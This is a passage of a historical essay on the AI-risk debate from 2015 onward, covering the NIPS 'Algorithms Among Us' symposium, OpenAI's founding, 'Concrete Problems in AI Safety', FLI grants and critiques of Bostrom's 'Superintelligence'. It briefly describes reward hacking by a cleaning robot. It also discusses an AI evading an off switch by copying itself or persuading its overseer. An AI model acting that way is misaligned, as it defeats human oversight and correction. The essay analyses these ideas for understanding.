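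A year later, on 10 December 2015, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan held a six-hour symposium called "Algorithms Among Us". In their announcement, Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us*, they wrote that the field must engage with public discourse "so as not to become the victim of it", as genetic engineering had. Their reason for holding the event was defensive, much like the fear of a hype backlash that made other researchers want the warnings to stop. They named privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main topics. The programme, given in CSER's *NIPS 2015*, also covered longer-term issues.

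| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Near-term issues | Dietterich, Lawrence, Ian Kerr, Erik Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez, Cynthia Dwork |
| Human-level AI: if, how and when | Dietterich, LeCun, Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg |
| Research priorities if it succeeds | Dietterich, LeCun, Ng, Legg, Dwork, Bostrom, Liang, Richard Mallah |

Bostrom and Liang also gave talks before the last panel. Bostrom was now presenting his case at a machine learning conference, and the panel included two of the best-known sceptics.

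Ng now compared worrying about general AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Alpha Centauri", according to Krakovna (2015) in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. In FLI's other report, *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) says Ng talked about the difficulty of travelling there instead. Ng argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so any longer forecast is useless. Shanahan, who was chairing, replied that someone who knows nothing about what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in 20. The same objection applies to Ng's own forecast of "hundreds of years".

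Krakovna reports that Ng also endorsed long-term safety research, saying it wasn't his cup of tea but somebody should do it. If so, he had dropped the strongest part of his argument about Mars, the premise that nobody could work on the problem productively. But Conn quotes a weaker statement, in which Ng said he was glad that "other parts of society" were studying "ethical parts of AI". That could mean unemployment, which he called the biggest challenge.

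LeCun compared research towards general AI to crossing mountains in fog, where a traveller can see some peaks but cannot tell how many lie behind them. He and Ng thought the field might go through another AI winter.

Legg, of DeepMind, said AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He thought the press was wrong to present the danger as imminent, but he wanted more work on it, including on how to keep a machine's goals stable, how to interrupt it safely, how to contain it, and how to turn thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into mathematics. Of the people whose remarks Krakovna reports, Legg went furthest towards treating Bostrom's book as a source of research problems.

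Lawrence says the symposium was "warmly received", and Krakovna says all three panels led to lively debate. Neither was a detached observer, since Lawrence was on the first panel and Krakovna had co-founded FLI and helped to organise the event. Conn, who wrote for FLI and helped with the symposium's web page, claimed that the panellists all expected AI to advance gradually and disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety. If Bostrom agreed that progress would be gradual, that was a large concession. The organisers had chosen the panellists, whose views may not have been typical of the field, and most respondents to the survey of the following spring were unconvinced that Russell's problem was worth working on yet.

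Musk had some influence on the symposium's subject, since Lawrence traces the banquet conversation to the public debate Musk helped to start. The symposium got its place on the programme because the NIPS committee had revived symposia in 2015, fearing that big topics such as deep learning would take over the conference. The committee selected three, including this one. Researchers were also arranging meetings without FLI's help. LeCun, who thought Musk was exaggerating, proposed one on the future of AI for New York the next month.

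### OpenAI

The day after the symposium, Musk and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It depended on a celebrity more than anything else that followed the warnings did. Musk had worried about who would control AI since before Bostrom's book was published. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, he tried to persuade Demis Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, which bought it in January 2014. Musk has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital forms of life.

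Emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how this worry led to the creation of a laboratory. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement, and Musk agreed. Both men concluded from the danger that they should build general AI themselves, and neither proposed waiting until somebody had solved the control problem, as Bostrom's argument requires.

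In a November 2015 email, Musk urged OpenAI's other founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so as not to look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI said in 2024 that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others. Russell and Tegmark were therefore referring to pledged money when they told ITIF that OpenAI might be the largest funding initiative in AI's history.

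Machine learning researchers had reasons to like the new laboratory whatever they thought of superintelligence. It had money, promised to publish its work, and hired Ilya Sutskever from Google to lead the research. Bengio, a critic of the alarm, became an adviser. Krakovna was more cautious, although she shared the founders' concern about safety. She thought publishing everything was clearly good in the short and medium term, but might not be once general AI was close. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who had told an interviewer that "we are not obligated to share everything".

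The founders soon said much the same in private. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He argued that if a machine's abilities rose very suddenly, and a safe machine was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous build the unsafe one. Musk replied that he agreed. Bostrom's ideas influenced this exchange more than anything OpenAI had said publicly about its purpose.

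### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective. They thought these cases tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. They used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems with the machine learning of the time. Each resembles something researchers had already proposed or explained.

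| Problem | What the cleaning robot does | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Daniel Weld's FLI project on planning without harmful side effects |
| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess so that it can't see it | The textbook vacuum cleaner that tips out dirt to collect it again |
| Oversight | Can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away | Christiano's FLI project |
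| Exploration | Experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket | Dietterich's FLI project, on learning safely |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Cleans a factory the way it learned to clean an office | Liang's FLI project, on systems that detect their own failures |

The problem in the second row is close to Bostrom's argument, but a researcher could study it with an ordinary program and publish the results without having any opinion about superintelligence. LeCun could object to Bostrom that nobody would build such a foolish machine, but that objection hardly applied to a paper about faults that machines already had.

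At least three of the six people who wrote the paper had taken part in FLI's programme. Christiano had received a research grant, and Jacob Steinhardt had received $88,050 for a summer school. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had reviewed applications while working at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. He was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy. According to its later review of the grants, he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

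Musk's money helped bring some of these people together and paid for a little of their work, but it didn't supply the ideas. Russell's textbook had described the cheating vacuum cleaner long before 2014, and Christiano and Steinhardt belonged to a circle that had taken the danger seriously before Musk mentioned it.

### Whether money bought agreement

A sceptic can read all this as evidence that researchers wanted grants. People who work on reliable software can call their work AI safety when funding is offered for it, and go on doing what they would have done anyway. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy said it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing the researchers' existing work.

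Open Philanthropy also tried to judge which projects had needed the money. It thought four were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. It thought six policy projects might well have gone ahead without the programme, as might eight by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and that already included many people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and said it had little confidence in these judgments. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, but that count doesn't show how much of the work was new and how much was old research with a new label.

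Applicants also had a reason to make the danger sound close. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, one funded proposal on computational complexity theory begins by claiming a general consensus in the field that "human-level AI will be reached within the next one or two decades". The survey of machine learning researchers a year later showed that there was no such consensus.

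Several people on the symposium's last panel also had FLI money. Bostrom, Dietterich and Liang had grants, and the chairman, Weller, had one of $50,000. Mallah was an FLI volunteer. The other panelists were Legg, Dwork, Ng and LeCun, and the last two were there to disagree.

But the grants gave researchers little reason to pretend to be worried, especially those who could easily raise money elsewhere. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped university overheads at 15%. Open Philanthropy suspected that such terms helped put off some strong applicants at leading institutions, and that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented.

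Grant applicants didn't need to pretend to be afraid of superintelligence. FLI asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Dietterich could promise that without changing his mind, because he had called for such research in print before he received a grant. The programme funded work on problems that both Bostrom's supporters and his critics thought worth solving. The long list of grantees therefore shows that many researchers were willing to do the work, but it is weak evidence of how many were afraid.

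Open Philanthropy reports that the open letter was part of the reason an official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then argued for language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The alarm thus helped persuade a government agency to ask for more AI research, although Atkinson had predicted that it would make governments stop paying for such research. Atkinson had also said that the kind of research the agency requested should begin.

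## Whether celebrity support damaged Bostrom's argument

Musk's tweets gave Bostrom's book a huge audience, but many AI researchers thought little of what Musk said about AI. His support may therefore have hurt Bostrom's argument by leading people to judge it by its famous supporters instead of by its author or its reasoning.

Celebrity support could have damaged Bostrom's argument by making researchers less likely to believe it or read it, or by making work on it riskier for their reputations. Any of these could have happened without the others. A book can attract more readers while becoming less respected, and a researcher who finds it convincing may prefer not to tell colleagues.

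### Who read the book

*Superintelligence* gained readers among the public. The Register (2015) introduced Bostrom as a professor perhaps best known for the book, "particularly since" Musk had mentioned it in a tweet. The Financial Times reports that the book became a *New York Times* bestseller and that Bill Gates strongly recommended it.

Support from Musk and Gates does not fully explain the attention Bostrom's *Superintelligence* received. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, two of the best-known moral philosophers alive at the time, considered the book important, and they probably knew of Bostrom without Musk's help. The article also suggests that the book drew a strong response because AI had recently advanced so much.

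Neil Lawrence, the machine learning researcher who described the banquet conversation at NIPS, read Bostrom's book because it had influenced so many politicians, physicists and business leaders. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read it after an acquaintance pointed it out to him, and reviewed it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build human-level machines, wrote more than 30 pages on the ideas in Bostrom's book and two other works.

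Nobody can count the readers Bostrom's book lost because of Musk, since the people he put off left no reviews of it. But few machine learning researchers would have picked up a philosopher's book about the distant future anyway, so there were not many to lose.

### How the association could have hurt

Critics often replied to the celebrities instead of Bostrom's book. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained about numerous newspaper and magazine pieces that claimed to refute Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of present AI, but those limits don't refute Bostrom. A researcher who saw only the exchange in the press would have seen a weak argument defeated and might have mistaken it for Bostrom's.

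The association persisted in a public lecture in which Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped to motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book, which he described as "applauded by Musk, Gates, and Hawking among others". Bostrom had already objected to this kind of treatment in *A Difficult Topic* (2015), where he wrote that people tend to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché, and that for some bizarre reason many feel they must discuss science fiction whenever machine intelligence comes up. Musk's remark about a demon made this worse, but people had already been watching *Terminator* films for 30 years.

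Researchers could also reject the warnings because of who gave them. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in one field and made claims about another. Galanos compiled a chronology of their press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were mostly absent from the debate. He recommended including them in policymaking and studying the networks that connect the famous commentators with the new institutes for research on future risks.

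If Galanos is right, researchers had reason to resent the celebrities, who were influencing policy on a subject the researchers knew better. But the article is about the press and governments, and doesn't measure what researchers thought of Bostrom. Celebrities also help an idea when their support gets it into policy documents. And "absent" fits Musk's tweets better than the Independent article, which Russell co-wrote, or the open letter, which AI researchers signed before any celebrity did. Reporters mostly overlooked those researchers, which may explain much of what Galanos observed.

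Seth Baum, who directed research at a small institute on global catastrophes, distinguished measures that outsiders impose on AI researchers, such as regulations, from measures that make researchers want to build safe systems (*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, 2017). He warned that outside measures can backfire if the people affected resent them. A ban on burning the American flag, for example, might lead more people to burn it in protest. He recommended that people who want safer AI choose messengers whom researchers respect, present the message in an appealing way, and encourage researchers to expect safe designs from one another.

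By these standards, Musk's answer at MIT was close to the worst possible message. He was an outsider who compared the researchers' work to summoning a demon and also asked for regulation. The open letter of January 2015 followed nearly all of Baum's advice two years before he gave it. Baum would have predicted the difference in how researchers received the two. But the letter also made much weaker claims, which are easier to agree with whoever makes them. Baum took his examples from subjects such as environmental protection because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI.

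The clearest evidence of hostility comes from Etzioni, who in Carmichael's *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk* called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" and said he had never heard anybody say anything good about him. He was exasperated that a man who invested heavily in AI and built self-driving cars would use religious imagery to attack the field. But Etzioni, one of Musk's harshest critics, judged Bostrom separately. He said he admired Bostrom's work, though he disagreed with many of his conclusions, and he thought it reasonable to study dangerous AI over a period of 50 or 100 years.

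Bostrom told Carmichael that he admired Musk for donating money as well as talking. He thought some alarm was useful because people had to notice the problem before anyone would fund work on it or choose to do it. Beyond that point, he considered alarm "counterproductive". He said, "What you don't want is to alienate the A.I. research community", whose members would have to put any safety techniques into practice.

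On this account, the warnings had served their purpose by mid-2015, when the problem was famous and FLI had awarded its grants. But Musk continued to issue them, and in July 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Subbarao Kambhampati, then head of the AAAI, replied that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. David Ha of Google responded to the claim that Musk knew more than other people, saying that he too had access to the most advanced AI and was not impressed. Both were annoyed with Musk, but neither is quoted as criticising Bostrom.

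### What researchers thought beforehand

If celebrity warnings caused the scepticism, researchers should have been less sceptical before the warnings began. In August 2013, nine months before the Independent article, Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, in Beijing. The five speakers included Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car.

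Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath was also on the panel. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembers the discussion as "intense but cordial" and Thrun as extremely optimistic. The panellists argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. When one of the optimists said that disasters wipe out only some group of people, Bryson answered that "groups are getting bigger."

She had wondered whether anybody would come, since it was a Friday afternoon and people could have gone sightseeing in Beijing, but the hall was full. So researchers were already interested in the subject, and some were already doubtful, before Musk had said anything about it in public.

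In May 2014, somebody on Reddit asked LeCun about Friendly AI, which was what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called AI that would not harm people. LeCun answered that researchers were still very far from building machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence, so there was time to work out what to do. But he added that people should take the problem very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. His answer came after the Independent article, published earlier that month, but before Musk's warnings and Bostrom's book.

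| Researcher | Earlier view | View once the warnings were famous |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Co-chaired a panel in 2008–09 that doubted an intelligence explosion and wanted more safety research | In January 2015, doubted that people would lose control and wanted research on it |
| Russell | In 2013, asked his colleagues what would happen if AI succeeded | From 2014, argued that the field had to change its aim |
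| LeCun | In May 2014, thought the danger very far off but serious | In 2015 and 2016, thought it decades off, signed the open letter and joked about robot takeovers |

All three kept roughly the opinions they had started with, but LeCun's tone changed, from a respectful answer about Friendly AI to the post that ended with "Checkmate". Reporters had been asking him about Musk in the meantime, so the warnings may have made him less patient with Bostrom. They don't seem to have turned him against Bostrom's argument, because he had never agreed with it.

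Three prominent people with settled views are the least likely to change their minds because of a celebrity. A young researcher who first heard of superintelligence from Musk might have reacted differently, but no one surveyed such researchers with the same questions before and after the warnings.

### Davis's objections

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, praises the first three chapters of Bostrom's book as the best survey of the subject he had seen, but finds serious flaws in the rest. He dated the review 23 October 2014, the day before Musk spoke of summoning the demon. He could have seen Musk's August tweets, but he doesn't mention Musk, Hawking or Gates.

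He thought that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and that the case for a fast intelligence explosion depended on this assumption. He argued that making a machine faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do everything B can, but it takes ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time was exactly what worried Bostrom. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, and people who had to wait would be unable to compete. However, MIRI accepted that a discovery might require a particle accelerator, and fast thinking doesn't make concrete set any faster. Speed therefore matters most where progress needs only thought, and Dietterich believed there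 were few such areas outside mathematics.

Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to a mouse facing a person, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice. In a 2015 passage that Brundage quotes, Bengio suggested that AI might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that such a limit could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent.

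MIRI answered that a machine's advantages, such as its speed and its ability to copy and edit itself, have little in common with the differences between animals' brains. This makes elephants a poor guide to what a machine could do, but it doesn't prove that there is no limit.

Davis's longest disagreement with Bostrom was about ethics. He thought that understanding human morality was one of the easier problems in AI, and that Bostrom's machine would have to solve it anyway, since nobody can manipulate people well without knowing what they consider right. He wrote that if the machine understands morality, it is hard to see why making it follow morality should be difficult. He proposed choosing a set of admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine not to do anything they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine couldn't change their preferences.

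Davis was right that machines would come to understand morality fairly easily, since an ordinary chatbot can now describe well what most people would disapprove of. But MIRI replied, much as Russell had replied to Brooks, that a machine can understand a morality without adopting it. Anyone who used Davis's rule before the machine was intelligent would have to define "disapprove" in code. If they waited until afterwards, they would have to trust the machine to apply the rule honestly.

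Davis considered computer vision at least as hard as giving a machine good values, and MIRI made another good point about this comparison. Engineers notice when a machine sees badly, and the machine is less useful until they fix it. But a machine with bad values may work perfectly well, so neither the machine nor its makers are under the same pressure to correct those values.

Davis also proposed an off switch hidden inside the machine, where the machine couldn't block it, and optionally attached to a small grenade. The grenade would work against a robot that barricaded itself in a room. It would be less useful against a program that had copied itself to other computers, or had persuaded the person holding the switch not to press it.

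MIRI objected that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims. It said that Bostrom had never called an intelligent machine easy to build or omnipotent, and that he had presented his equations as "intended for illustration only". Some of this is fair, which means that a careful specialist working from the book itself could overstate its argument before Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" made headlines. Celebrities therefore can't be blamed for every misreading.

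The exchange was also friendly. Davis thanked Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for comments on a draft, and MIRI called the review one of the more substantive critiques of its assumptions. Another reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, called the review "refreshing". Davis said he did not object to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he thought they wouldn't need to affect any research in the foreseeable future. Soares, who agreed with Bostrom, told the Washington panel the next year that he didn't want anyone to stop doing AI.

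### Lawrence's objections

Lawrence reviewed Bostrom's book in 2016, after the celebrity warnings, so his review is a better test of whether they had prejudiced researchers against it. He thought its plot had a lot in common with a James Bond villain's scheme, with enough technical detail to sound plausible but too many fragile steps. The reasons he gave had nothing to do with Musk.

One reason was that prediction has limits. Small errors grow as a forecast extends further ahead, and beyond a certain point extra computing power hardly helps. For this reason, Lawrence expected intelligence to level off above the human level, but not unimaginably far above it. Bostrom's supporters can accept the limit and still worry, because a machine only has to predict further ahead than its opponents, just as a forecaster who can predict the weather for five days will beat one who can manage three.

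Lawrence also thought Bostrom's machine was a contradiction, because it would be a genius at everything yet do one thing very stupidly. People balance many conflicting goals, and he argued that a machine with one simple goal would be worse at this than people, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. Whether he is right depends on what "intelligence" includes. If it includes having sensible goals, Bostrom's dangerous machine is by definition not a superintelligence. But it could still be better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, and they would have the same reasons to fear it.

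Lawrence's most interesting objection concerned a machine that has made a million paperclips and keeps using up the world's resources to check that it counted correctly. He thought a machine that handled uncertainty properly would stop, because it makes no sense to use energy for such a doubtful benefit.

Suppose the machine scores 100 points for making exactly a million paperclips, and calculates a 99% chance that it has. A recount would let it correct a mistake and raise that chance to 99.9%, so the recount is worth 0.9 points on average. If the machine loses one point for the electricity each recount uses, it stops. If its makers forgot to include that penalty, it recounts, and then has a smaller reason to recount again. Lawrence expected the machine to stop because he had built energy into his own definition of intelligence. Bostrom worries that somebody will leave the penalty out.

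Lawrence used Jules Verne to explain why he doubted the value of early preparation. In 1865 Verne correctly imagined that Americans would be the first to reach the moon, but he had them fired there from an enormous gun. This illustrates Ng's point better than Mars does. Anybody who had worked on the safety of Verne's trip would have spent years on how to survive the gun. But they might also have worked on how to breathe in space, which would have been useful however people got there. Russell hoped his research on machines' objectives was of this second kind.

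Lawrence was most bothered that Bostrom left out the role of data. Recent progress had come from huge amounts of data, much of it personal, and Lawrence thought machines could already use it to predict people's behaviour without being superintelligent. This explains why someone in the field might find the book beside the point, though it doesn't contradict Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute then invited Lawrence to give a seminar about his criticisms, and he accepted.

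Davis and Lawrence both read the book and remained unconvinced, and their doubts didn't depend on its celebrity support. Dafoe and Russell made a related point in MIT Technology Review, where they told Etzioni that the book owed its impact to its explanation of the danger, which he hadn't addressed. Davis's and Lawrence's reviews don't show what researchers who never read the book thought, and those researchers were the most likely to judge it by its supporters.

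### The cost of being seen with the idea

Musk may have made long-term AI risk a more embarrassing subject, but it wasn't respectable before the celebrities' warnings either. Brundage describes the earlier writing on it as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books.

There is little sign that Musk's support damaged Bostrom's argument. Researchers applied for Musk's money in large numbers, and a main machine learning conference gave Bostrom a platform in 2015. But both allowed people to work on safety without saying that they feared extinction, so they don't show how much saying so openly would hurt a researcher. Russell and Legg said so and kept their standing, but a doctoral student looking for a job had much more to lose, and the record contains hardly anything from doctoral students.

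Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI experts as divided into "presentist" and "futurist" factions. Once a field has factions, working on a subject can look like joining a side, which is a drawback even for somebody who is only curious about the problem. Musk may have deepened this division, though the disagreement about priorities predated his warnings.

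Fame could also discourage people from disagreeing. The Financial Times quotes an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and thought that runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" existential threats, but who didn't want to criticise him publicly. This reluctance may have been ordinary politeness towards a colleague.

### When it is fair to discount a famous outsider

Researchers who ignored Musk because he didn't work in machine learning were being reasonable when he asked people to take his word for something, but not when he offered an argument.

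Suppose a researcher who hasn't read Bostrom's book thinks there is a 20% chance that its argument is sound, and then hears that somebody has endorsed it. The table shows the probability she should then assign, by Bayes' rule, for each of three imaginary endorsers.

| Endorser | Chance of endorsing it if sound | Chance of endorsing it if unsound | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell good arguments from bad | 50% | 50% | 20% |
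| Prefers dramatic claims, which are more often wrong | 40% | 60% | 14% |
| Careful specialist | 60% | 20% | 43% |

If a researcher thinks Musk can't judge such arguments, his endorsement shouldn't change her estimate of whether Bostrom is right. It should count against Bostrom only if she believes Musk is more likely to endorse a bad argument than a good one. Some researchers probably did believe that, but even then, the endorsement lowers her estimate only slightly in this example.

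Once a researcher has read Bostrom's book and checked its reasoning, Musk's endorsement hardly matters, because his tweets don't change the danger the book describes. A researcher who understands the argument but rejects it because of its supporters commits the same fallacy as a fan who accepts it because of them.

A busy researcher can't check every claim. It was fair to discount Musk's prediction on Edge heavily, because outsiders had no way to check it. It was also fair for a researcher to leave Bostrom's book unread, as long as she didn't then claim to have refuted it.

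Who counts as an outsider also depends on the question, because the argument crosses several fields. Hawking and Wilczek were the insiders on what the laws of physics allow a machine to compute. Whether a goal can be combined with any level of intelligence is partly a philosophical question. Machine learning researchers know best how current systems work and how hard they are to improve, which is relevant to how fast an intelligence explosion would be, but they are outsiders too when they forecast what society will be like in 50 years.

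### Messages and messengers

A small study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, gives some idea of what puts machine learning researchers off. Vael Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected researchers who had published at three leading conferences in 2021. They had 28 of them read or watch a series of introductions to AI safety and rate each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

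The researchers preferred technical material written for people like them. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", came first overall. Long, philosophical pieces on the danger by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith did badly, though people already worried about AI tended to admire them. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* reports that in their comments the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophy and an emphasis on fears, and wanted empirical evidence.

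If researchers had the same tastes in 2014, they would probably have disliked *Superintelligence* even without Musk's support, because it was a philosopher's book about human extinction and contained no experiments.

But the ratings don't show which material changed anybody's mind. Several readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so researchers could easily like them and go on as before. The study also can't separate reactions to a text from reactions to its writer, because technical people wrote most of the technical pieces. One reader proposed giving researchers the same texts with the writers' names switched. Vael Gates thought status was important, but replied that they probably wouldn't have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

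In the proposed experiment, four groups would each read one text, either careful or crude, with either Musk's name or a respected researcher's name on it. The results might be as follows, using made-up average ratings.

| | Researcher's name | Musk's name |
|---|---|---|
| Careful text | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Crude text | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Here Musk's name lowers the score by half a point, and the crude text lowers it by one and a half. Only two of the four combinations of speaker and wording occurred in 2014, because Musk was crude and researchers such as Russell were careful. Anyone who compares those two sees a gap of two points and can attribute all of it to Musk's name, although three quarters of it comes from what he said.

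One result in the real study suggests that reputation isn't the only thing that matters. The machine learning researchers preferred a talk by Vael Gates, who was not an AI researcher, to a piece by Russell, who had written the field's textbook. They may have liked the talk because it was about what other machine learning researchers thought.

### After Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Bengio and Hinton, two of the most respected people in machine learning, later came to share the worry, and their earlier reasons for dismissing it are some evidence of what had kept researchers away. Bengio's objection in 2015 was the wall of complexity. When Hinton began to warn about AI in 2023, he said he had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Both are objections to Bostrom's premises, and neither involves Musk. But people don't always know why they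 believed something, and few would volunteer that they had ignored a good argument because they disliked the man promoting it.

Their change of mind gave the warning more credible advocates. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in which a speaker said it would be mad to ignore the danger, because many of the people warning of extinction had built the technology and won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. The speaker named Hinton and Altman before mentioning a letter that Musk had signed. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) also introduces the concern by naming Hinton and Hassabis.

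In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Prince Harry signed it, but so did Hinton and Bengio, so critics can no longer answer, as they could in 2014, that the famous people worried about AI don't understand it.

If researchers had resisted the argument mainly because celebrities were making it, their resistance should have faded when Hinton took over from Musk as its public advocate. Surveys show more worry than before, but AI also improved enormously over the same years, which explains the increase at least as well. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and can't dismiss either of them as an outsider, still calls the fear preposterous.
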